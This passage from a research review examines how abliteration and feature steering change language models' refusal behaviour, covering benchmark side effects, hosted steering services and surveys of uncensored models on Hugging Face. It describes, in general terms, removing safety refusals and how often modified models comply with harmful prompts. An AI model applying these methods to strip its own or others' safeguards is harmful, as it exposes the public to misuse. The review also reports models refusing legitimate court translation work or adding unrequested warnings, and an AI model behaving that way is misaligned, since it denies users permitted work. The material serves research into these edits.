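Removing the refusal direction also removes part of the representation of any concept that overlaps with it. People who download an edited model usually expect only its refusals to be gone, but other behavior may change too. The loss might also be too small to notice. To find out, researchers give the edited and original models the same tests, mostly on tasks unrelated to harmful requests.

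### Knowledge, mathematics and longer reasoning

Arditi and colleagues ran six standard tests on each of their 13 models before and after the edit. These included MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects), GSM8K (school math word problems), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

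| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Outside TruthfulQA, the researchers could not distinguish most changes from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, whose GSM8K score fell from 48.1 to 41.8. On a small sample of harmless instructions, the edited Llama 3 8B gave almost the same answers as the original, and some were identical.

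The small rise in loss on Llama 3 8B's original answers to harmless requests also appeared in the other 12 models, where it ranged from 0.003 to 0.068. A model predicts its own writing unusually well, so almost any change to its weights would probably raise this loss, even one that didn't make the model worse.

Later studies also found little change on MMLU. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions. Ablating the refusal direction raised four scores slightly and lowered two, by at most 2.1 points. Ablating a random direction had similarly small effects. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 2.8 points, and no other model's score moved by more than 0.6.

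MMLU may miss some of the damage, however, because the model only has to choose a letter. In a mathematics problem each step depends on the one before, so a small early error can make the final answer wrong. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared three ways of making the edit on three models. Average MMLU scores fell by less than a point with each method, but changes on GSM8K, a mathematics test, ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8. Both extremes came from the same model, Yi 1.5 9B, which scored 70.9% before the edit, 72.4% after one method and 52.1% after another. The gain is within the test's margin of error, but the loss is far outside it. Young made each edit only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs.

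The method that caused this loss searches for an edit that removes refusals while changing the model's first-word probabilities on harmless prompts as little as possible. In Young's results, the size of that change poorly predicted the loss in mathematical ability. Of the three models, DeepSeek 7B had the smallest change in first-word probabilities but lost 4.5 points on GSM8K, while Mistral 7B had the largest and lost 0.2 points.

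Removing the refusal direction may do more damage to models that reason at length before answering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested four of them on competition mathematics, advanced science questions and difficult reasoning problems. Scores fell in all but two comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. The paper suggests that the refusal direction partly overlaps with general abilities. Its directions came from activations recorded during the models' reasoning, whereas Arditi and colleagues took theirs from the end of the prompt, so the edit may have removed something the reasoning used.

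The claim that ability survives the edit is thus well supported for short factual questions and less secure for problems with many steps.

### Why TruthfulQA scores fall

TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 of Arditi and colleagues' models. Wollschläger and colleagues found larger losses, from 3.0 to 8.3 points, when they ablated the difference-in-means direction in seven models. They ran the test with each model's chat template, while Arditi and colleagues left the templates out, but the choice of models probably accounts for more of the gap. Llama 3 8B, the only model in both studies, lost 3.4 points without the template and 4.1 with it. A template might make the loss larger by putting the model into the setting in which it learned to refuse.

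Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the drop in TruthfulQA scores, since MMLU scores hardly changed. Arditi and colleagues point instead to the subject matter. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. One question is why the government lies about the "truth" that UFOs are alien ships. The unedited Llama 3 8B's answer was that the government doesn't lie about this and that no conclusive evidence supports the claim. The edited version's answer also included a statement that there was no definitive proof, but it then gave possible reasons why governments might hide the truth.

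In this example, the edited model still had the relevant fact but no longer used it to reject the question's premise. Correcting a premise resembles refusal, because in both the model declines to give the user what they asked for. If the two behaviours share part of their representation, removing refusal would also weaken the tendency to correct people. A single example can't establish this, but researchers could test it by checking whether the edit lowers scores more on questions with a false premise than on neutral ones.

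Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a model to stop refusing also lowered its TruthfulQA score, so the loss isn't specific to abliteration. Wollschläger and colleagues' optimized directions suppressed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction but lowered the score by only 1.8 to 4.4 points. Part of the usual loss therefore comes from something else in the difference-in-means direction. The rest may be an unavoidable result of removing refusal, or the search may have failed to find a direction that lowers the score less.

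### Calling the market without refusing

Tests with right answers can reveal a loss of ability, but they are less suited to detecting a change of inclination, such as a tendency to be hopeful or hesitant. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, a July 2026 draft by the independent researcher Aleksander Fafuła, tests for such changes by having models predict each week whether each of 60 shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange will go "up" or "down". Skill hardly matters in this task because weekly share movements are close to a coin flip. If one model answers "up" more often than another on the same evidence, the reason is probably a different inclination rather than better knowledge.

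Fafuła tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B against edited versions of each, both released by the same publisher. The models read reports and debates about each share, written by AI analysts in an automated fund simulator that he runs. He froze this material so that every model read the same text. Each model then played the fund's research director. It made a decision, stated its confidence from 0 to 1, and wrote one sentence criticizing that decision. With 60 shares, 18 weeks and five repetitions, each of the four models made 5,400 decisions, or 21,600 in total.

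None of the models ever refused the task, so the differences below can't come from refusals that disappeared.

| Change after the edit | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| "Up" calls | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words, per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
| Concessive words such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 | +1.00 |

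Fafuła calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole weeks, since calls made in the same week depend on the same news. The interval for the extra "up" calls was 8.5 to 16.0 points in Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 in Qwen. The intervals for the other changes in the table also excluded zero.

Both versions of each model were tested on the same market, so the market's rise during most of the test doesn't explain the gap. The edited models also made more "up" calls in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points in Gemma and 10.3 in Qwen. They were no better at predicting. The edited Gemma did better than the original in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, as we would expect from a model that predicts rises more often.

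After refusal was removed, stated confidence rose in Qwen but fell slightly in Gemma, so the edit did not simply make models bolder. Although Gemma's average barely changed, the share of its calls with a confidence of 0.60 or less grew from 16% to 30%. The edited Gemma used fewer words of doubt while giving lower confidence figures. Its decisions were as consistent as before, and in all four models, repeated answers to the same question agreed at least 91% of the time.

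### What the preregistration covers

Before collecting the data, Fafuła registered three main hypotheses. The results confirmed the first, that edited models would make more "up" calls.

The second hypothesis was that unedited models would state a confidence of 0.45 or below more often than edited ones. Almost no calls from any model had a confidence that low, so the hypothesis was not confirmed. Fafuła chose the 0.60 threshold after seeing the data, and at that threshold Gemma's result goes against his prediction.

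The third prediction was that edited models would express less doubt in their self-criticism. Fafuła had promised to settle the list of doubt words before the run but compiled it afterwards, so he treats this result as exploratory. When he counted only uncertainty words, expressed doubt fell in both model families, but when he also counted concessive words, it rose in Gemma and fell in Qwen. The findings on average confidence and on the length of the self-criticism are also exploratory.

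He also departed from the plan by analysing individual calls without first combining the five repetitions. Resampling by week makes this choice cautious, and it is unlikely to have produced the main result.

The study has other limits. It is a draft by one author and covers one task, in Polish, with the model always playing the same role. The extra "up" calls might reflect a general positivity unrelated to finance. Both edited models came from one publisher whose exact procedure isn't fully public, so the publisher may have changed more than the refusal direction. Fafuła also didn't compare the edit with a random change of similar size, so the results show that these edited models behave differently, but not that removing refusal in particular is the cause.

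The absence of refusals also shows less than it might seem to. Ablation can alter activations on harmless prompts too, and the refusal direction might carry something like general caution even when a model isn't close to refusing. If so, the optimism would be a side effect for the operator, but still closely related to what the edit removes.

### Packaging errors that looked like effects

Fafuła discarded two sets of results because the edited and unedited models differed in more than their weights.

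Fafuła's first comparison was a pilot study of the original and edited versions of a model, each compressed with a different quantization method. Only the original gave low-confidence answers, which seemed to show that the edit removed doubt. When he used uncompressed copies, the edited Gemma gave more low-confidence answers than the original. Decisions in the pilot also changed between repetitions in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% in the final study. He attributes much of this instability to noise from the compression and to a more complicated prompt.

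The second error was the outdated chat template in the edited Gemma's download. It turned the system prompt into programming notation, with visible codes in place of line breaks. The model still answered, so the error wasn't obvious. Fafuła found it by checking the prompts token by token against the logged token counts. He then discarded all the edited Gemma's calls and collected them again with the original template. For the large companies, the gap in "up" calls was wider in the new data, so the error had hidden part of the effect. The edited Qwen also came with a rewritten template, but it produced identical prompts.

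Researchers who make the edit themselves, as Arditi and colleagues did, can run both versions with the same template and software. An operator who installs a model someone else edited also gets the template packaged with it, and a faulty template could change the model's behaviour as much as the edit does.

### Answering is not the same as answering well

A model that no longer refuses a request may still answer it badly. Most studies of abliteration measure only compliance (whether the model attempts the task), not competence (whether the result is correct and useful). For example, Arditi and colleagues used a classifier to judge answers to 159 harmful requests. An answer counted as successful if it got past refusal, and no one checked whether its content was accurate. By this measure, 78% to 84% of the edited Qwen models' answers were successful, compared with 7% to 10% before the edit.

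The edit adds no knowledge, so any gain in competence must come from abilities the model already had but did not use. We therefore expect an edited model to perform about as well on tasks it used to refuse as on similar tasks it always accepted. Testing this requires legitimate tasks that models sometimes refuse, and someone who can judge the quality of the work.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) examines the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where staff use models on the court's own machines to draft translations and summaries. Criminal rulings can describe violence and sexual offences in detail, and some models refuse to process them or add unrequested warnings. The researchers selected the 100 most severe of 648 candidate passages and built 5,200 translation and summary tasks from them. They tested Llama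 3.3 70B on these tasks before and after abliteration.

The edit reduced refusals from 6.8% to zero but warnings only from 7.9% to 5.1%, so the edited model sometimes did the work and still added a warning. Removing refusal largely left this safety habit in place too. The researchers report that the edit had almost no effect on the quality of the work. However, language models scored the work, their quality ratings agreed only roughly, and the researchers did not check them against human experts' ratings. An average over all the tasks would also mostly reflect the 93% that the unedited model had already completed. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that the edit did no obvious damage to this work, but weak evidence about how good the newly completed translations are.

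Outside the court's tasks, the edit lowered TruthfulQA scores by 5 to 7 points and made the model much more likely to answer harmful requests. On a smaller sample, a one-sentence system prompt that identified the court halved the refusal rate without changing the weights.

*Not All Refusals Are Equal* found that edited models mainly answered harmful requests similar to those used to find the direction. Some edited models therefore still refuse many other harmful requests, and a low refusal rate on one set of requests doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

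### Self-reports and dispositions

Asking an edited model about itself is a poor way to learn what the edit did. Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B five requests and asked which it would accept. The edited version gave the same answers as the original, listing the three harmful requests as ones it would reject, even though the edit had removed most of its refusals in practice. Its reasons no longer made sense, however. The reason it gave for rejecting one dangerous request was that it was a factual question and not a creative one. This is only one example, but it suggests that a model can still describe its old rules after it has stopped following them.

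The edit can also change what models report about their internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models could detect a concept's vector that was sometimes added to their activations. The score was the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms. Partly ablating the refusal direction raised this score in all five models tested. At the most favourable settings, the gain ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo 3.1 32B to 58.2 in Gemma 3 27B. Ablating a random direction of the same size usually produced no improvement, so this effect, unlike the optimism in Fafuła's study, has a control that ties it to refusal.

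The largest gains probably overstate the typical effect. At one fixed strength, the average gain was negligible in OLMo and 32.9 points in Gemma. The false-alarm rate at each setting also came from only ten trials. Chat models may learn to deny having internal states much as they learn to refuse, which could explain the gains. This would fit Joad and colleagues' finding that ablating a safety direction stopped more than half of Gemma 2 9B's refusals of questions that treat it as a person.

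Together, these studies make it unlikely that an operator gets the same model minus refusals. The shift towards optimism was consistent across two model families, but the evidence comes from one task and one source of edited models. The same kind of edit can raise or lower confidence, so an operator cannot predict which way a model's judgements will lean just from knowing that it was edited. All of these tests used short exchanges, and Young notes that nobody has measured how edited models behave over thousands of interactions. An operator who plans to let such a model make decisions would have to compare it with the original on the intended task, using the same template and compression for both.

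## Feature-steering services: what hosted control of internal concepts has shown

A company that hosts a model can let customers adjust selected concepts without giving them the weights. The services that have offered this used feature steering, which meant training an SAE on the model's activations, naming its features, and letting people strengthen or weaken them while the model ran. The results show how precisely a feature controls behaviour, including refusal, and how much control the provider keeps.

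### One feature for one day

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* introduced a public demonstration of feature steering in 2024. The company had found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model, that became active in response to text about the Golden Gate Bridge or images of it. Turning the feature up made the model mention the bridge in most of its answers. When someone asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The developer Simon Willison reported in a post, also called *Golden Gate Claude*, that he asked for pelican names and the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

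Visitors to Anthropic's website switched this version on by clicking a logo. The demonstration offered only the bridge feature, at a strength Anthropic had set, although the company wrote that the same method could change features related to dangerous code, criminal activity or deception. Anthropic took the demonstration offline after 24 hours.

Anthropic called the edit "precise" and "surgical", in contrast to a system prompt that tells the model to pretend to be a bridge. The model's answers show that the feature influences what it talks about, but not that everything else stayed the same. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, dlouapre's account of an open replication on Llama 3.1 8B, found that only a narrow range of steering strengths worked and that it was hard to find one that suited different prompts. Steering several Eiffel Tower features at once worked only slightly better than steering one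 good feature.

### The range in which steering worked

In *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), Anthropic tested the method more systematically on 29 of the millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Most of the 29 related to social bias or politics. The researchers varied the steering factor, the multiple of a feature that they added, from −20 to 20.

Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply. The range was about the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. These strengths are on Anthropic's own scale, so they can't be used to decide how strongly to steer another model.

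The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the decline. The researchers asked the model to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". With a gender bias awareness feature set to 5, the model completed the sentence and added a comment about pronouns in nursing. At 12, it discussed men in elementary teaching and never completed the sentence.

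Even inside the safe range, features affected topics that their labels didn't mention. The table shows what happened as the steering factor rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | Effect on the labelled topic | Effect on another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score up 10% | Age bias score up 13% |
| Anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers up 50 points | Anti-immigration answers up 21.6 points |
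| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9 points | not reported |

The anti-abortion feature changed answers about immigration over five times as much as the immigration feature did. More encouragingly, raising a "multiple perspectives" feature from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

These measurements are noisy because the researchers used multiple-choice questions and estimated each result from ten sampled answers. They also steered the model while it read the question, so steering may have changed how the model understood the question as well as how it answered.

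Prompts also had side effects. When Durmus and colleagues replaced a prompt expressing general support for abortion rights with one expressing general opposition, anti-abortion answers rose from 12.8% to 83.0%. Anti-immigration answers rose about half as much, from 16.3% to 51.5%. Steering with the anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers about 43% as much as anti-abortion answers. Some of the spillover may therefore come from how the model associates political opinions rather than from a flaw in steering.

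The 29 features included one for refusal and one for "safety consciousness", but none of the evaluations counted refusals.

### What Ember's customers could change

Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered much more choice. In September 2024 it released a preview for Llama 3 8B, described in its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. In December it launched Ember, which it called the first hosted interpretability API. Customers could steer Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B by choosing features and setting their strength. They could also describe a behaviour in a short prompt and have the software select the features and strengths.

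Ember could also apply steering conditionally. Goodfire built a version of the model that raised a refusal feature only when it detected a pattern typical of jailbreaks. The company claimed this greatly improved resistance to jailbreaks without affecting performance, speed or cost.

Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered customers' prompts and the model's answers. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features. According to Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, the company removed about 30% of the features for the 8B model and 3.5% of those for the 70B model. Those figures include "dead" features, so they overstate how many the company removed as harmful. Removing a feature stops customers from steering with it but leaves the concept in the model.

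An example from Goodfire shows that steering can make a model's answers less accurate without an obvious warning. The company asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature for pirate speech, and another language model scored the answers for coherence and pirate style. At a strength of 0.6, the answer was fully in pirate style and most of its facts were correct, though it got the galaxy's size wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong. At 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, but the score was still high because Goodfire had not asked the scoring model to check facts. Goodfire did not know how steering interfered with the model's recall.

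### Which services remain

Neither Golden Gate Claude nor Ember's steering interface is still available. Goodfire announced in February 2026 that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. Its current product, Silico, is a research platform for training and debugging models, not a ready-made chat model with adjustable concepts. Customers can request access, according to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview, gives a price of $1,000 a month per seat for enterprise customers.

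The closest remaining equivalent is Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Users search for a feature by its explanation and set its strength, positive or negative, with a slider, according to a May 2026 copy of the site's documentation page *Steering*. Users who sign in can also enter their own vectors. Steering works only on models the site runs itself.

Neuronpedia's *Fall Update* announced steering for one of these models, Llama 3.3 70B, with Goodfire's features. Goodfire had published the SAEs for both Llama models (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*), so Neuronpedia could offer the features, and they remained available to the public after Goodfire deprecated its own interface.

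### Raising a refusal feature

If refusal had its own feature, a provider could offer a control that made a model more cautious and changed nothing else. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues tested this idea in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using Phi-3 Mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. They recorded which SAE features were active while the model refused one harmful request, then amplified candidate features to see which increased refusal on other requests. Several did, and the researchers used the most effective one for their main tests.

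They clamped this feature, holding it at a fixed value instead of adding to its current one. They tried a moderate and a strong value and compared both with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. The unsafe and safe prompts in the table come from the WildGuard test set.

| Measure | Unsteered | System prompt | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
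| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success of jailbreaks over several turns | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Moderate steering raised refusal of unsafe prompts by 32 percentage points and refusal of safe prompts by 35, so the feature mostly made the model refuse more often whether or not a prompt was safe. The system prompt preserved the model's abilities better and was better at stopping jailbreaks spread over several turns. Steering did better on the safe but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest, where the moderately steered model refused 36.4% and the prompted model refused 55.2%.

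The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower test scores. On MMLU, the steered model chose answer C far too often. Under strong steering, it scored only 11 points above the 25% expected from random guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be more entangled with general ability than people had assumed, but their control experiment suggests a broader cause. When they amplified a feature for Western philosophy, test scores could fall even further than with the refusal feature. In one answer, the model wrote that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore probably comes mainly from holding a feature at an unusually high value. Conditional steering, as in Ember's jailbreak example, could avoid much of this damage by leaving ordinary prompts alone, but the result would then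 depend on how well the detector worked.

Llama 3.1 8B also showed the trade-off seen in Phi. Steering with a refusal feature raised its refusal of unsafe prompts from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered its MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

O'Brien and colleagues did not compare the feature with the usual difference-in-means refusal direction. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) argues that a test of SAE control isn't convincing without such a comparison at matched strength. The Phi results show that this feature doesn't control refusal cleanly, but they don't show that the difference-in-means direction would do better.

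Another possible problem is that one feature captures only part of refusal. *REINS* (2026), a study of SAE steering for stronger refusal, describes editing a single feature as too small an intervention for a signal spread across layers. This is consistent with the large shared core of refusal features that Joad and colleagues found in Gemma. Steering for other behaviours can also weaken refusal as a side effect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that this can happen because the vectors for those behaviours can partly align with the refusal direction.

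### Steering compared with asking

A customer who wants a model to talk about baseball can simply tell it to. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether steering could do better. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and tried to bring each concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then rated every answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

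3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is low if any one rating is low. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. This penalizes steering that is too weak to introduce the concept as well as steering so strong that the answer falls apart.

| Method | Average score, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means steering | 0.239 |
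| SAE feature steering | 0.165 |

Prompting scored much higher on the larger model, at about 1.07, while SAE steering stayed below 0.2 on both models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor feature labels partly explain the low SAE scores. If a label is wrong, the test may score a feature on a concept it never represented.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to remove this handicap. They looked for features whose activity matched the topic tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. They dropped rare tags and features with little influence on the output, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On some of the sites' topics, steering Gemma 2 9B then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher overall, although the gap in the concept rating almost closed.

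This shows that AxBench underestimated the best SAE features, but it is less certain that those features match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the earlier study, which used different concepts, and did not run LoRA on the new ones. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because their labels were simpler, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also started from features that matched a concept well, whereas a customer starts from a concept and may find that no feature fits it.

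The most favourable recent result for steering comes from Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*. Morise used steering to control what kind of question a model wrote about a given topic, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. Each of the seven kinds had its own vector, which combined many SAE features. For five of the seven kinds, steering Gemma 2 9B produced the intended kind of question more often than a prompt instruction did.

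The comparison has weaknesses, though. Morise reported the best result from a range of steering strengths, which favours methods whose strength can be varied. In the main experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, the same language model filtered the examples used to build the vectors and judged the results, so the steered outputs may fit that model's criteria for each category especially well. The task is also much narrower than AxBench's.

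For a customer, a prompt is still the better default for introducing a topic, but a carefully built vector may be worth trying when a prompt fails on a narrow task. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and see more use for it in research than in products.

### What a feature's label establishes

A service that offers thousands of features can't have people study each one, so it usually relies on software to name them. Anthropic's labels described the topics of text samples in which a feature was active. A user can learn from a good label when the feature tends to be active in the kind of text examined, but not what will happen when someone turns the feature up or whether it is the model's only representation of the concept.

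AxBench contains direct evidence that recognizing a concept and producing it are different. Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose, for each concept, the SAE feature that best detected it. The chance that a feature was more active on a text with the concept than on one without it rose from about 0.70 to 0.92. But the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so knowing better when a feature was active did not help predict its effect.

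A feature's label can correctly identify its subject without showing which way steering will change the model's behavior. Turning up a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score, although the label implies that it would reduce bias. Anthropic suggests that the model may have overemphasized gender in its answers.

Some labels do not identify a clear subject. Neuronpedia lists one of Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B features as "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres", which mixes a brand name with English, German and French words. A language model wrote this label, and the page shows no score for its accuracy. Wu and colleagues note that automatic labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

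Jørgensen and Hansen tested their labels by steering, but the result depends on the judge, and they found texts that matched the concept but that the judge had rated 0. Such a test also can't rule out effects nobody thought to measure, like the anti-abortion feature's effect on what the model says about immigration. A provider that relies only on labels to decide which features to withhold could therefore miss one with harmful effects.

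### What a provider can take back

The provider of a hosted service runs the model, so it can withdraw a feature from every customer at once. It can also log requests and filter answers, including those that become harmful through an unexpected side effect of steering. These controls protect the public only if the provider uses them, and a company could instead host a model with its refusal direction removed.

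Goodfire could screen every request sent to Ember, but anyone with enough hardware can combine the SAEs it published with Meta's open weights and steer the model without Goodfire's filters. Goodfire judged that publishing SAEs for these models would not meaningfully increase risks such as biological misuse or persuasion, because the models themselves were not capable enough. It said it would develop safety tests as its work scaled up.

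Withholding a refusal feature would also do little to protect an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can compute a refusal direction without an SAE. On a closed model, it would deny customers a control they could not build themselves.

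## Surveys of edited models in circulation

Providers of hosted models can log how people use them, but nobody can do this for models that run on private machines. Researchers instead count repositories on Hugging Face (public folders of model files) and test samples of the models. Most of these surveys cover all kinds of modified models, including fine-tuned and merged ones (merging combines the weights of several models), so abliterated models are only part of their totals.

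### Counting the models

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of models for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, or about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site. It missed modified models whose publishers used none of the search words, and because "roleplay" was one of those words, it may have included models that had not been modified to remove refusal.

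In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to rely less on labels. They collected 17,104 models and recorded which earlier models and datasets each one came from. A model fine-tuned on data stripped of refusals, for example, is probably uncensored even if its page has no such label. The team trained a classifier on these origins and on the models' descriptions. It correctly classified 98.9% of a test set of models they had already labelled, half of them uncensored. Keyword matching was correct for only 74.2%, which suggests that keyword surveys like Sokhansanj's contain many errors.

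The classifier identified 11,598 uncensored models in data from July 2025. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards as uncensored, whether or not someone had removed the safeguards. The most downloaded model in their set, with almost 20 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a pre-trained model that never had safeguards. They attributed only 548 of the 11,598 models to abliteration.

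An NPR report from May 2026, published by WXXI News, put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. It also cited research by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. According to that research, abliterated models now outnumber those modified in other ways.

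In September 2026, NCITE (2026) itself gave a lower figure, "more than 5,000", and said the number had risen steadily from none in 2023. Both figures could be true, since 6,000 is more than 5,000. NCITE may also have used different search terms or repeated an older count. Neither source explains how the models were counted, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline, and the tenfold growth since 2024 is only approximate.

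| Source | Date of count | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards | 11,598, of which 548 attributed to abliteration |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories matching keywords | 8,608 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| NCITE | September 2026 | Abliterated models | More than 5,000 |

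### Copies and downloads

After someone publishes an edited model, other people often upload quantized versions, and each upload may count as another model. Lin and colleagues found that 8,647 of their models, about 75%, were compressed versions of others. If the same share held for the 6,000 abliterated models, they would represent about 1,500 separate edits, but nobody has published such a count.

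Compression also makes the figure of 548 hard to compare with the later ones. Lin and colleagues sorted models by how their publishers had made them, so a quantized copy of an abliterated model could count as compressed. A search for "abliterated" would probably find both the original model and the copy. Some of the apparent growth from 548 to 6,000 in less than a year may therefore come from differences in counting method.

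Downloads are a better guide to interest, but they don't show how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository and does not publish how many people made them. One person can add 30 downloads by loading a model onto a fresh rented machine every day for a month, and a website that downloads a model once may serve it to thousands of people. The count also leaves out copies that people share elsewhere.

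Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads across the repositories in his survey, though 837 repositories had no download figures. By comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single unmodified model, had 38.4 million. Judging by their labels, 47.5% of the repositories held quantized models, but these accounted for only 10.1% of downloads. Many of the copies that inflate the repository count are evidently downloaded little.

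The five largest accounts had 60.6% of the tracked downloads, and the top 20 had 85.8%. One account held 18.5% of the repositories. The study's abstract attributes the 60% share to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts, but the detailed results attribute it to five. Most publishers appear to be individuals or small teams. Sokhansanj sees the concentration of distribution as an opening for community regulation. It doesn't show that only a few people make the edits, since some of the largest publishers specialize in converting models to other formats.

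### How modified models answer unsafe requests

Both surveys also tested samples of models, because a model labelled as modified may still refuse. Sokhansanj chose 20 modified models that could run on high-end consumer hardware, favouring large and recent ones from different families. Fifteen had "abliterated" in their names, and publishers had also fine-tuned some of these. He gave the 20 models and five unmodified ones 50 unsafe prompts, then used GPT-5 to judge the answers. GPT-5's judgement of whether the model had complied matched his own for 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers.

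On average, the modified models complied fully or partially with 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. The increase was smallest for prompts about bias and stereotypes. For plainly harmful instructions, average compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Larger models were not consistently more or less compliant than smaller ones. The modified models gave nonsensical answers 2.6% of the time and failed with an error 0.6% of the time, while the unmodified ones did neither.

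The comparison has two weaknesses as a measure of the edit's effect. Most of the 20 modified models had no counterpart among the five unmodified ones, so differences between model families may have affected the averages. The meaning of "unsafe" also varied. Almost half of the prompts tested Chinese rules, and one asked for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which is lawful to write in many countries. A model that answers such a request may be behaving as its developer intended.

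Lin and colleagues tested modified models alongside the models they came from, using 55 harmful prompts and a sample of 12 models for each method of modification. The abliterated models answered 68.0% of the prompts without a refusal phrase, compared with 12.5% for their originals. Phrase matching can miss indirect refusals, but GPT-4o also rated the abliterated models' answers as more harmful, with an average of 4.32 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.52 for the originals. Compressed models answered 68.1%, close to the 71.9% for the models they came from, so a quantized copy of an edited model is likely to behave much like the edited model itself.

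Tech Against Terrorism piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in 2026, grading nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organization had identified. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up, and its stated purpose was harmful, neutral or benign.

Two of the 27 models were publicly available versions from which third parties had removed the safety training. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals, and another 15% gave a warning followed by the content. The organization tested the two modified models against their standard counterparts, but its published results give no separate figures for those counterparts, so the pilot doesn't show how much of the modified models' compliance came from the modification.

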